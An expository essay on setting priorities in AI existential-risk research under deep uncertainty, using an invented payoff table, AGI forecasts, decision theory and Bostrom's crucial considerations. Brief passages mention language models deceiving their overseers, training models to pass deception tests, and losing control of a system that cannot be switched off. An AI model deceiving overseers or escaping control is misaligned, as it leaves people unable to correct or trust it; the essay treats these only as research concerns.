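# Setting priorities in research on existential risk from AI when the strategic situation cannot be fully analysed

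## The choice researchers face and the uncertainty in it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose any real say in what happens to them. Researchers in universities, companies and non-profit institutes try to reduce this risk. Some test and retrain the models that companies sell today, some work on theory, and some study treaties and regulation. There is not enough money or skilled labour to do all of this work fully, so researchers and funders have to set priorities.

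Strategy research is the study of which goals and lines of work would most reduce the risk, as opposed to the work itself. It has little agreed knowledge to start from, since AI researchers disagree even about how large the risk is. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, at 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question, about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more and about half gave less than 10%. The answers date from December 2024, and only one in ten of those invited replied. Respondents were also judging something unprecedented, so they had no past frequencies on which to base their estimates.

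### A team with three years of funding

Take a small team of six researchers with funding for three years. It can do one thing well. Engineers who spend those years running experiments on language models will not become theorists at short notice, and contacts among arms-control officials take a long time to build, so a change of course halfway would waste much of the grant. The team is considering three programmes:

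- Programme A is safety work on present model designs, such as tests that reveal whether a language model deceives the people who oversee it.
- Programme B is theory for designs that nobody has built yet.
- Programme C develops methods for verifying international agreements, for instance ways for an inspector to confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model.

The value of each programme depends on how AI develops, so the team describes three possible scenarios. In scenario 1, AI that matches human experts across nearly all intellectual work arrives early, through present methods. In scenario 2, it arrives late, through new methods. In scenario 3, governments agree to slow development down. The team then gives each programme a payoff in each scenario, with a higher number meaning a larger reduction in existential risk. The example and its numbers are invented.

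| Programme | Scenario 1: early arrival, present methods | Scenario 2: late arrival, new methods | Scenario 3: agreed slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety of present designs | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| B: theory for future designs | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| C: verification of agreements | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Programme A does a great deal of good if present designs turn out to be the ones that matter, and almost none if new designs replace them. Programme B does a great deal of good if new designs take over, but almost none in scenario 1, where the theory comes too late for anyone to use. Programme C does some good in every scenario, but never a great deal.

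The standard way to combine such numbers is expected value, the sum of an option's possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three scenarios, the expected value of A is 10p₁ + 1p₂ + 4p₃. If each scenario has a probability of one third, the expected value is 15/3 = 5 for A, 12/3 = 4 for B and 14/3, or about 4.67, for C. On those figures the team should choose A.

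If the team gives every scenario equal probability, the result depends on how it happened to divide up the future, even though equal probabilities may seem a modest way of admitting ignorance. Suppose a colleague splits scenario 2 in two, according to whether a company or a government laboratory finds the new methods, and leaves the payoffs unchanged. There are now four scenarios at one quarter each, late arrival has half the total probability, and B has the highest expected payoff, at 5.25 against 4.5 for C and 4 for A. Had the colleague split scenario 3 instead, C would have the highest, at 5 against 4.75 for A and 3.75 for B, although nothing about the world would be different. The probabilities therefore have to come from evidence of some kind, and the natural source is the work of people who forecast AI progress.

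### What forecasters expect

Experts' newest forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) lie decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, gave 2047.

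Because of the condition, an expert who holds exactly these views reaches even odds overall only when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts much earlier dates. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The 2028 date and the panel's 2050 date do not contradict each other as they stand, because the first is for software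 work at a leading AI company and the second is for nearly all office work in the economy.

The wording of a question alone can shift a forecast by half a century. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

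It would be convenient if definitions accounted for the whole disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, conclude that they account for only part of it. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, with human researchers directing and checking it.)

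Events since the spring have widened the spread. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. If nobody deliberately slows development, they all now expect 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that a company would sooner keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration as large as the one they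 now infer had a probability below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Outsiders have to take METR's estimate largely on trust because, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that, whoever is right, a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

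Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. Using data released by OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, he finds that the systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. If he is right, forecasts based on benchmark trends start too high, though under exponential growth even a large error in the starting point shifts a forecast by only a few doubling times.

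Recent track records favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to treat 2050 as the cautious default, especially since the panel answered months before METR's report came out. But eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that reach decades ahead.

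The team's scenarios also depend on method and politics, for which the evidence is much poorer than for dates. On method, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that present methods suffice and 26.2% that they might. Taken at face value, this favours scenario 2 over scenario 1. However, the sample is very small, and 22.3% of the respondents said that AGI already exists, so they can hardly all have meant the same thing by AGI. On politics, the AI Futures Project has since August based all its forecasts on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not estimate how likely the agreed slowdown in scenario 3 is.

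### Grades of uncertainty

Decision theorists have tried to classify the different ways of not knowing a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe two classifications. The better known is from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957. Under certainty, each action leads to one outcome that the chooser knows in advance, as when a fixed price buys a fixed number of hours on a computing cluster. Under risk, each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. A laboratory that has run an unchanging model thousands of times on the same kind of test task is in this position, because the model's past failure rate is a good guide to the next run. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely unknown, or not even meaningful".

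Luce and Raiffa divided this last category into partial and complete ignorance. A team is partially ignorant if it thinks an agreed slowdown is less likely than not but cannot say by how much. If it has no grounds for thinking one unbuilt design is more likely to succeed than another, it is completely ignorant on that point.

Warren Walker and colleagues proposed a finer scale in 2003. Its first level below certainty is statistical uncertainty, which corresponds roughly to risk. The second is scenario uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to assign probabilities to them. Whether governments will agree to slow AI development is a fair example, since researchers can easily describe a treaty or the failure to reach one but struggle to say what would cause either. The third level is recognised ignorance, in which even the basis for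 writing scenarios is weak and people are aware of this. For instance, researchers recognise that nobody knows what law would relate the training of a system far more capable than its makers to its behaviour. The last level is total uncertainty, in which people are not even aware of what they are missing.

Walker and colleagues also asked where in a model the uncertainty sits, and the payoff table has some in every place they name:

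- *Context*, or what the model includes. The table has no column for an early arrival by new methods, or for a late arrival by present ones.
- *Structure.* The table treats each programme's benefit as independent of what other teams do, which may be false.
- *Parameters.* If A's payoff in scenario 1 were 8 instead of 10, C would come first at equal probabilities.
- *Inputs*, the data that go into the model. METR's redacted evidence is one such input.

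A team could be confident about one of these and quite lost about another.

Philosophers and economists use the word unawareness for cases in which someone has not thought of an outcome, an option or a consideration that bears on the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad place it mainly at the deep end of Walker's scale. Nobody can give a current example of their own, but forecasters try to allow for it. In August 2026 Lifland made his forecast longer than his model's because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. Partly for similar reasons, Brendan Halstead cut his model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Both corrections pointed towards later dates, but the November surprise pointed towards earlier ones. That surprise at least concerned a quantity the model contained. An outcome nobody has thought of gets no probability, and a missed argument may overturn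 a plan that one expected only to adjust, in which case it is a crucial consideration.

"Deep uncertainty" usually refers to the worse end of these scales, where the probabilities, the model or the list of possibilities is unknown or disputed. Someone may also be between deep uncertainty and ordinary risk, with enough evidence to rule out many probabilities but not enough to settle on one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level for this to Walker's scale, just below statistical uncertainty. The usual way to represent such imprecise belief is the set of all probability functions that the evidence allows. A reader who trusts all the AI Futures forecasters equally, and sees no reason to average their forecasts, could use the whole range from 35% to 65% as the chance of full white-collar automation before 2028.

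The team can do the same with its three scenarios. Suppose its members agree only that each scenario has a probability of at least 20%. The set then contains every assignment in which p₁, p₂ and p₃ are each at least 0.2 and add up to 1. Because expected value is a weighted sum, each programme's highest and lowest expected values occur at the set's corners, where one scenario has a probability of 60% and the other two have 20% each.

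| Probabilities of scenarios 1, 2 and 3 | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Expected value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 7.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Each programme ranks first at one corner of the set. A team member who accepts the November forecasts will lean towards the first row and choose A. Another, who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough, will lean towards the second and choose B. A third, who expects governments to step in once the danger is clear, has grounds for C. The midpoint, which is the equal assignment, also favours A, but the team would need a reason to trust it more than the corners, and the forecasts don't provide one.

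Some philosophers suspect that in cases like this one, nobody has a justified view about which option has the better total consequences. They call this condition cluelessness. The team must still commit its three years, so it needs a way to choose even if nobody can defend the probabilities. Some decision rules don't use probabilities.

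## Why a complete strategic analysis is out of reach

A decision rule that doesn't use probabilities still needs a list of scenarios and a payoff for every programme in each of them. Three scenarios make a crude list, but four obstacles stand in the way of describing the future fully before the team commits its grant. There are too many combinations to work through, every model leaves something out, a new argument can reverse the ranking, and it takes thought to decide how much thought the choice deserves. The number of combinations has the most impressive mathematics behind it, but it is probably the least serious obstacle.

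### Too many combinations

The team's scenarios draw on three yes-or-no questions, about early arrival, present methods and an agreed slowdown. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but the table has only three columns. A strategist would want to add factors such as who leads the field, how hard it is to make a capable system do what its makers intend, and whether rivals can steal the leading systems. Ten factors with three values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so the team would have to estimate 177,147 payoffs to compare three programmes in every combination. At ten minutes per payoff, six people who each work 1,600 hours a year would need slightly more than three years, which would take up the whole grant.

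Much of that work would be wasted, because many combinations lead to the same ranking. If only two of the ten factors affect which programme comes first, nine combinations are enough, but the team would have to know which two factors matter.

Plans that react to events multiply much faster. Suppose the team could switch programmes every year, after seeing which of three developments had occurred. A three-year plan then names a programme for the start, for each of the three possible situations after one year, and for each of the nine after two. That makes 13 decisions with three choices each, or 3¹³ = 1,594,323 plans. Over ten years, the number of plans has more than 14,000 digits.

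A lone planner can avoid most of this work by summarising everything she has seen in a single estimate of the current situation and planning from that. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that planners who each see something different generally cannot do this. Companies, governments and funders involved in AI strategy are in this position, since each knows only part of what is going on.

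Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove how hard it can be to plan for several agents who each observe different things. (The date is that of an online copy. An expanded version came out in 2002.) In their model, the agents share one goal. At each step, every agent makes its own observation and picks an action based only on what it has observed itself. The actions together change the situation and earn a reward. The problem is to decide whether any set of plans achieves an expected total reward of at least K within T steps, where T is smaller than the number of possible situations.

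With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of that length. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, an exponential of an exponential. By comparison, known exact methods for one agent with incomplete information take exponential time.

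The proof encodes a tiling puzzle as a planning problem. The puzzle has a large square grid and rules about which types of tile may lie next to each other. Two agents each learn one randomly chosen position, without learning the other agent's position, and name a tile for it. They lose a point if their two answers break the rules. They can be certain of never losing a point only if they agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid. Forty random binary digits are enough to pick two positions on a grid of more than a million squares, so a short planning problem can encode a very large puzzle.

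A worst-case result of this kind shows that some very hard cases exist, but the choice between Programmes A, B and C may not be one of them. Computer scientists believe that finding the shortest route through many stops is also intractable in the worst case, yet delivery firms still find good routes. The theorem also concerns the exact optimum, whereas the team would accept a plan clearly better than its current one. In other respects the model makes planning too easy, because its agents all share the same goal, unlike rival companies and governments, and the planner starts with a complete table of probabilities and rewards. The team has no such table, and this is a bigger problem than the theorem, which rules out a general method for finding perfect plans but leaves plenty of room for useful partial analysis.

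### What a small model leaves out

The statistician Leonard Savage's theory is the standard foundation for maximising expected value with personal probabilities, but he thought it applied directly only to small problems. His example in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) is making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Two states of the egg and three acts give six consequences, which completes the analysis. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, there are four states instead of two.

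In principle, a person using the same method would choose one plan for the rest of his life, covering every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead consider only a "small world", a simplified problem in which they can examine every state and every act. Savage could give no complete rules for choosing a small world and believed that the choice depended on judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's modern followers ignore the restriction to small worlds.

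Savage builds a small world by neglecting distinctions between states. He sees a use for leaving out a state entirely only when the person considers it virtually impossible. The team neglected distinctions by grouping many different futures under each heading, but it also left out early arrival by new methods, which is far from impossible.

Grouping different futures into one scenario does no harm if they have the same payoffs, or if the table uses their correct average. But suppose that A's payoff of 10 in scenario 1 assumes that AI companies adopt the team's tests, and that the payoff is 1 if they don't. If the chance of adoption is 50%, the correct entry is 5.5. With the three scenarios equally likely, A's expected value then falls from 5 to 3.5, which puts it last, behind B at 4 and C at 4.67. Better forecasts of AI progress would not have exposed the mistake, because it is in A's payoff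 rather than in the probabilities of the scenarios.

Savage's appeal to experience works well for omelettes because cooks have made enough of them to know which questions matter, but nobody has lived through the arrival of AI that matches human experts. The team can ask colleagues what it has missed, and this will often help, but a more detailed model isn't always more accurate. If two effects roughly cancel, a model that includes only one of them is less accurate than a model that includes neither.

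### Arguments that reverse the verdict

A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that reverses a conclusion about what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, illustrates this with a hiker who has been fine-tuning her course and the amount of water she carries. She then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, so reading the needle more carefully won't help her.

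A deliberation ladder is a sequence of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in opposite directions. Bostrom's main example asks whether to fund nanotechnology, and part of it comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. It has seven steps:

1. Fund it, because it could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because states or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which might threaten humanity's existence.
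3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it sooner or later if it is possible at all, and irresponsible developers would make the danger worse.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible developers are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare.
5. Fund it as heavily as possible now, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower level of technology and takes longer, so it leaves more time for serious preparation.
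6. Oppose funding, because it would be better for superintelligent AI or ubiquitous surveillance to come first. Either could remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not remove theirs, and humanity will have to face those dangers anyway.
7. Don't oppose funding, because this would antagonise scientists. A small group has little influence on national budgets but might persuade friendly researchers to add safeguards.

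The fifth step is the least intuitive, and an example with invented figures may help. Suppose a project would take 20 years if it started today, but 12 if it started in ten years. Waiting would delay the technology by only two years, from year 20 to year 22, but would cut the period of serious preparation from 20 years to 12.

Bostrom sees no reason to think the ladder stops at seven. However, some steps are less absolute than they look, and their neat alternation is partly a product of how they are written down. The fourth and fifth are both about time to prepare, and one could weigh them against each other with estimates of how long projects take. The seventh changes the question from what would be best for the world to what a small group can achieve.

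Bostrom gives several reasons to expect ladders to be common when someone tries to do the most good for the whole long-term future. In ordinary life, billions of people have tried to live well and found out what works, so few basic discoveries remain. People get no such feedback about the far future. The goal itself may be hard to define, for instance if the universe is infinite. Humanity may also be close enough to a turning point to influence it but too far away to see how. Some of the concepts people use to think about these questions are recent, so major discoveries may still remain.

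### Wei Dai's argument about visible problems

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, November 2025) describes a similar reversal for AI safety research itself. Dai divides safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can see and understand them. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand is plainly unsolved, such as a model's willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons, but they may well release one despite a problem they don't see. His later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while accepting the constraints that safety requires.

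If this is right, solving a visible problem removes a reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the obscure problems. Work on highly visible problems could therefore have low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. Making an obscure problem visible would be almost as good as solving it. A successful research programme might go from reducing risk to increasing it partway through, when the problem it addresses becomes widely understood while others remain obscure.

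Programme A includes work on both sides of this distinction. A test that reveals hidden deception makes an obscure problem visible, which Dai favours. A training method that gets models to pass the test may solve a visible problem and bring release forward. This argument could change the team's choice even if A remains beneficial. If the scenarios are equally probable, C overtakes A once A loses a little more than a tenth of its payoff in scenario 1.

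Several people who replied to Dai denied that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies to release a system under competitive pressure even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai answered that his argument then applies to whichever problems would hold up a release. This keeps the argument valid, but it may then apply to few problems. The Pentagon contract is weak evidence about what a company does when its own tests reveal a danger.

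In a longer reply, one commenter called the model "far too simplified" and gave the example of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was joining Anthropic to work on the document that sets out how its models should behave. The commenter thought a mediocre document would hardly slow Anthropic down, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would come just as soon, and with a worse document. The same person argued that problems are often easiest to solve once they have become visible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. Dai himself mentions a related objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on present models may build the knowledge and skills that harder, less visible problems require.

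Others who replied went further than Dai. One argued that progress on visible problems often makes obscure ones worse. His or her main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Another argued that anyone who properly allows for undiscovered considerations should be clueless about the value of all efforts to reduce AI risk.

Dai's conclusion holds only if leaders are holding back because of a particular problem, solving it would lead them to go ahead, and researchers would have made good use of the extra time. All three will be true for some problems and companies but not others, so the argument is a reason to check whether anyone is waiting for a given piece of work, not to condemn safety work on present models in general. It is more troubling as evidence of how much strategists have missed. Dai was amazed that nobody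 seemed to have written down such a simple argument in two or three decades of discussion. One replier found its core in a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, though even that talk came late in the discussion.

### How long a verdict is likely to last

A simple calculation shows how undiscovered considerations could affect confidence in a verdict. Suppose each further consideration independently has probability f of reversing a yes-or-no verdict, such as "A is better than C". After m more considerations, the verdict is the same as today's if the number of reversals is even.

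Write u for the probability that the verdict currently matches today's. One more consideration leaves a matching verdict alone with probability 1 − f and restores a reversed one with probability f, so the new value is (1 − f)u + f(1 − u). The distance of this value from one half is 1 − 2f times the old distance. Since u starts at 1, which is one half above one half, the probability after m considerations is

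(1 + (1 − 2f)ᵐ) / 2.

| Further considerations (m) | f = 0.05 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If each new consideration independently has a probability f of reversing the verdict, then with f at 0.3, today's verdict is no better than a coin toss as a guide to the verdict after ten more considerations. With f at 0.05, the two verdicts have about a 67% chance of matching, mostly because there is about a 60% chance that no reversal occurs. Nobody has measured f for questions of AI strategy. Bostrom's ladder can't be used to estimate f, because he chose it to show reversals.

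The assumption that reversals are independent and equally likely may also be wrong, because analysts might tend to find the largest considerations first. Suppose the first consideration has a 0.3 chance of reversing the verdict and each later one has half the chance of the one before. As considerations accumulate, the probability that the verdict ends up where it began levels off at about 0.60. After the first three, the current verdict has about a 0.93 chance of lasting, so the early analysis is worthwhile. Dai's experience suggests that important arguments don't always come first, though one example isn't conclusive.

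Considerations also differ in size. If A is far better than C, only a very strong new argument can change their order, whereas a weak one could erase A's lead of a third of a point at equal probabilities. Considerations also often share a premise. If AI companies turn out to ignore all outside research, several arguments for and against Programme A fail together, and counting them separately exaggerates how much there was to learn. This suggests looking first for arguments that could change a payoff by several points and for premises on which many other arguments depend, although it doesn't give the team a value for f.

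### Deciding how long to think

The team can't search for such arguments forever, so it has to decide when to stop. In principle, it should stop when its time would be better spent on other work. But estimating when that is also takes time, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate it.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrates the regress with a choice between $100 and a prize that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The chooser has the number in front of her, so in one sense she has all the information she needs. She could try to work out the answer, but she may not know how hard that is or whether her calculator can do it. She could buy a book of methods, but she would first have to judge whether it is worth buying. Each attempt to model her uncertainty gives her new options, which bring new uncertainty.

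Economists have a particular reason to worry about this regress. It seems inconsistent to assume that people choose actions imperfectly because perfection takes too much effort, yet choose their methods of deciding perfectly. Lipman proves that the regress can be closed in one sense. If the sequence of ever larger sets of options continues far enough beyond every finite stage, it reaches a set that already contains every way of refining one's view of the options in it. An economist can then consistently assume that the person picks whatever seems best to her from that set.

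Lipman's theorem solves a problem for the economist who models the chooser. The chooser doesn't run through the infinite sequence, and Lipman allows that her perceptions may be "totally inaccurate". The team therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to spend another month on strategy. Any real deliberation ends when somebody acts on a judgement they haven't examined further.

Two older ideas apply when a complete analysis is out of reach. In 1955 the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The chooser sets a standard, examines options one after another and takes the first that meets it. She can raise the standard if good options prove easy to find and lower it if they prove scarce. Simon called the general condition bounded rationality: people act with a purpose but, as Competition Policy International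 summarises his view, with limited and often unreliable information. His procedure needs no complete list of options, but the result depends heavily on the standard. If the team accepts any programme with an expected value of at least 4 at equal probabilities, all three qualify and it will take the first one it examines.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended "muddling through" in 1959. He argued that officials rarely work out all their aims and compare every possible policy. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one of them, see what happens and make another small change. They can manage without a complete theory because they can correct the mistakes of one step in the next.

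Step-by-step correction works only for errors that people survive and notice in time. They may be able to correct a flawed test for deception if someone finds the flaw while the models are still weak, but they could not correct the loss of control of a system they can't switch off. Small steps also suit the team's own decision poorly, because its skills and contacts take years to build. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the team might get only one round of feedback before the most important events. Step-by-step correction is still sensible for choices the team can easily reverse, such as which experiments to run next.

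### Bostrom's tentative remedies

Bostrom said he had no "crisp answer" to the problem of undiscovered considerations, but he suggested several things to do in moderation, such as avoiding hasty actions, especially irrevocable ones. This is good advice when waiting keeps options open. But the team's grant period and AI development both continue while the team waits, so a long delay can be as irrevocable as a decision.

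He also recommends investing in more analysis, both to find missing considerations and to piece together those that people only partly understand. He adds that because new considerations keep turning up, a striking argument should change one's estimates less than it first seems to warrant. The reversal calculation gives a rough idea of how much less. If each reversal swaps the order of two programmes but leaves the size of the gap unchanged, the expected lead is today's lead multiplied by (1 − 2f)ᵐ. With f = 0.05 and ten considerations to come (m = 10), A's lead of 0.33 over C shrinks to about 0.12.

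Bostrom suggests handling uncertainty about morality itself by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and doing what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. A person whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing might also give more weight to nearer and more ordinary aims until the reasoning settles. That is a reasonable response to confusion, but it helps the team little because its funders gave it money to reduce existential risk.

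His last suggestion is to improve civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with more emphasis on using power well than on having more of it. He grants that a crucial consideration could overturn this too. In the meantime, he recommends borrowing a practice from computer chess, where a program calculates some moves ahead and then scores the position with a simple formula.

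## Judging options by simpler goals and rules

A perfect chess player would follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and then pick the move that leads to the best result. No computer can do this, because the number of lines grows exponentially. The programs Bostrom has in mind stop about a dozen moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula called the evaluation function. A typical formula adds up the pieces on each side, with a queen worth many pawns, and gives extra points for mobile pieces, a safe king and control of the centre. Players who have these advantages tend to win, though having them is not the same as winning.

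Economists similarly judge policies by a mixture of national income, unemployment, inequality and the state of the environment. Bostrom looks for a formula of this kind for people who want to improve the whole long-term future. He has much less evidence than a chess programmer. Masters chose the features in the chess formula after long experience of finished games, and a computer can learn the weights from results. There is no such record for advanced AI, so the features and weights have to come from argument.

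### Maxipok

Bostrom's first proposal is maxipok, the rule to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb that will sometimes give the wrong answer. Its appeal is easy to see in symbols. If p is the probability of an OK outcome, V the average value of OK outcomes and F the average value of the others, the expected value of the future is

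pV + (1 − p)F = F + p(V − F).

If an action changes only p, it does good whenever it raises p, and nobody has to estimate V or F.

The rule can go wrong when an action changes V or F. Suppose p is 80% and failure is worth nothing. One project raises p to 81%, which adds 0.01V. Another leaves p unchanged but makes OK futures 2% better, which adds 0.8 × 0.02V = 0.016V. Following maxipok means choosing the first project, although the second does more good. Bostrom mentions modest improvements of this kind as one exception. Another exception involves futures far worse than extinction, because it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make them less likely.

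The rule covers risk over all time, so Bostrom also states it as minimising the integral of existential risk. If r(t) is the rate of risk at time t, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e raised to the power −∫r(t)dt. Suppose that safety follows a period of danger. A rate of 0.2% a year for a century gives an integral of 0.2 and an 82% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a rate of 5% a year for three years gives 0.15 and 86%. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which gains little by saving fuel so that it can hover for longer. However, the comparison helps only if safety does follow the dangerous years, and people who worry about advanced AI doubt that it will.

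The team choosing between Programmes A, B and C already follows maxipok, because the payoffs in its table are reductions in existential risk. The rule doesn't help the team estimate those reductions.

### Nearer goals

Bostrom breaks maxipok down into more practical goals: more wisdom, more international peace and cooperation, and faster progress in some technologies but slower progress in others. The best possible future would need advanced technology, but the order of arrival matters. Humanity should have enough insight to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) correctly before anyone builds it, and enough peace to keep powerful technologies out of wars. Differential technological development is the policy of slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it.

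Bostrom sets two tests for an intermediate goal. People must be able to tell whether a particular action serves it, and they must have strong reasons to be sure whether advancing it would do good or harm overall. At this stage he leaves aside how much anyone could do to advance it.

There is often a trade-off between how clearly good a goal is and how easily it can be used to judge particular actions. For someone who wants to do the most good, "maximise expected value" is a good goal by definition, but it gives no help in judging any particular action. It is easy to count the people in a lecture room and think of ways to attract more, but very hard to say whether having more people there makes the world better. Among more serious goals, wisdom is more like maximising expected value, and economic growth is more like filling the lecture room.

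A small calculation shows why Bostrom recommends a compromise. Let a be the probability that an action serves a goal, and g the probability that the goal is good. Assume that the two judgements are independent and that an action which doesn't serve the goal works against it. The action then does good if both judgements are right or both are wrong, which has probability ag + (1 − a)(1 − g). This probability is 0.59 both for a measurable goal of doubtful value (a = 0.95, g = 0.6) and for a vague but excellent goal (a = 0.6, g = 0.95). It is about 0.75 for a goal with a = 0.85 and g = 0.85.

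In 2014 Bostrom gave a tentative list of developments to favour. He wanted faster progress on controlling AI, but somewhat slower progress in AI itself and in computer hardware. Faster computers would leave less time to prepare, and they might let people build AI without understanding it well. He also wanted the leading AI project to be years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures.

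He was much less sure about other items:

- *Economic growth.* He found its sign very difficult to tell, and people who had thought hard about it disagreed.
- *Preventing small and medium-sized catastrophes.* This looks good, but a small disaster might lead people to build safeguards against a larger one. Even after a collapse, it is unclear whether the civilisation that recovered would be more careful.
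- *Whole brain emulation*, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He guessed that more funding would be bad, but his research group held many different views.
- *Synthetic biology.* He thought it looked bad, but it might also help to improve human intelligence, which he wanted to happen faster.

Bostrom imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. This is good by common-sense standards, but if the main long-term effect is to speed up AI slightly, she may have made the world worse in expectation.

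Even with a correct list of which changes are good and which are bad, one action can cause some of each. For example, helping the leading AI project widens its lead, which Bostrom wanted, but also brings advanced AI sooner, which he didn't.

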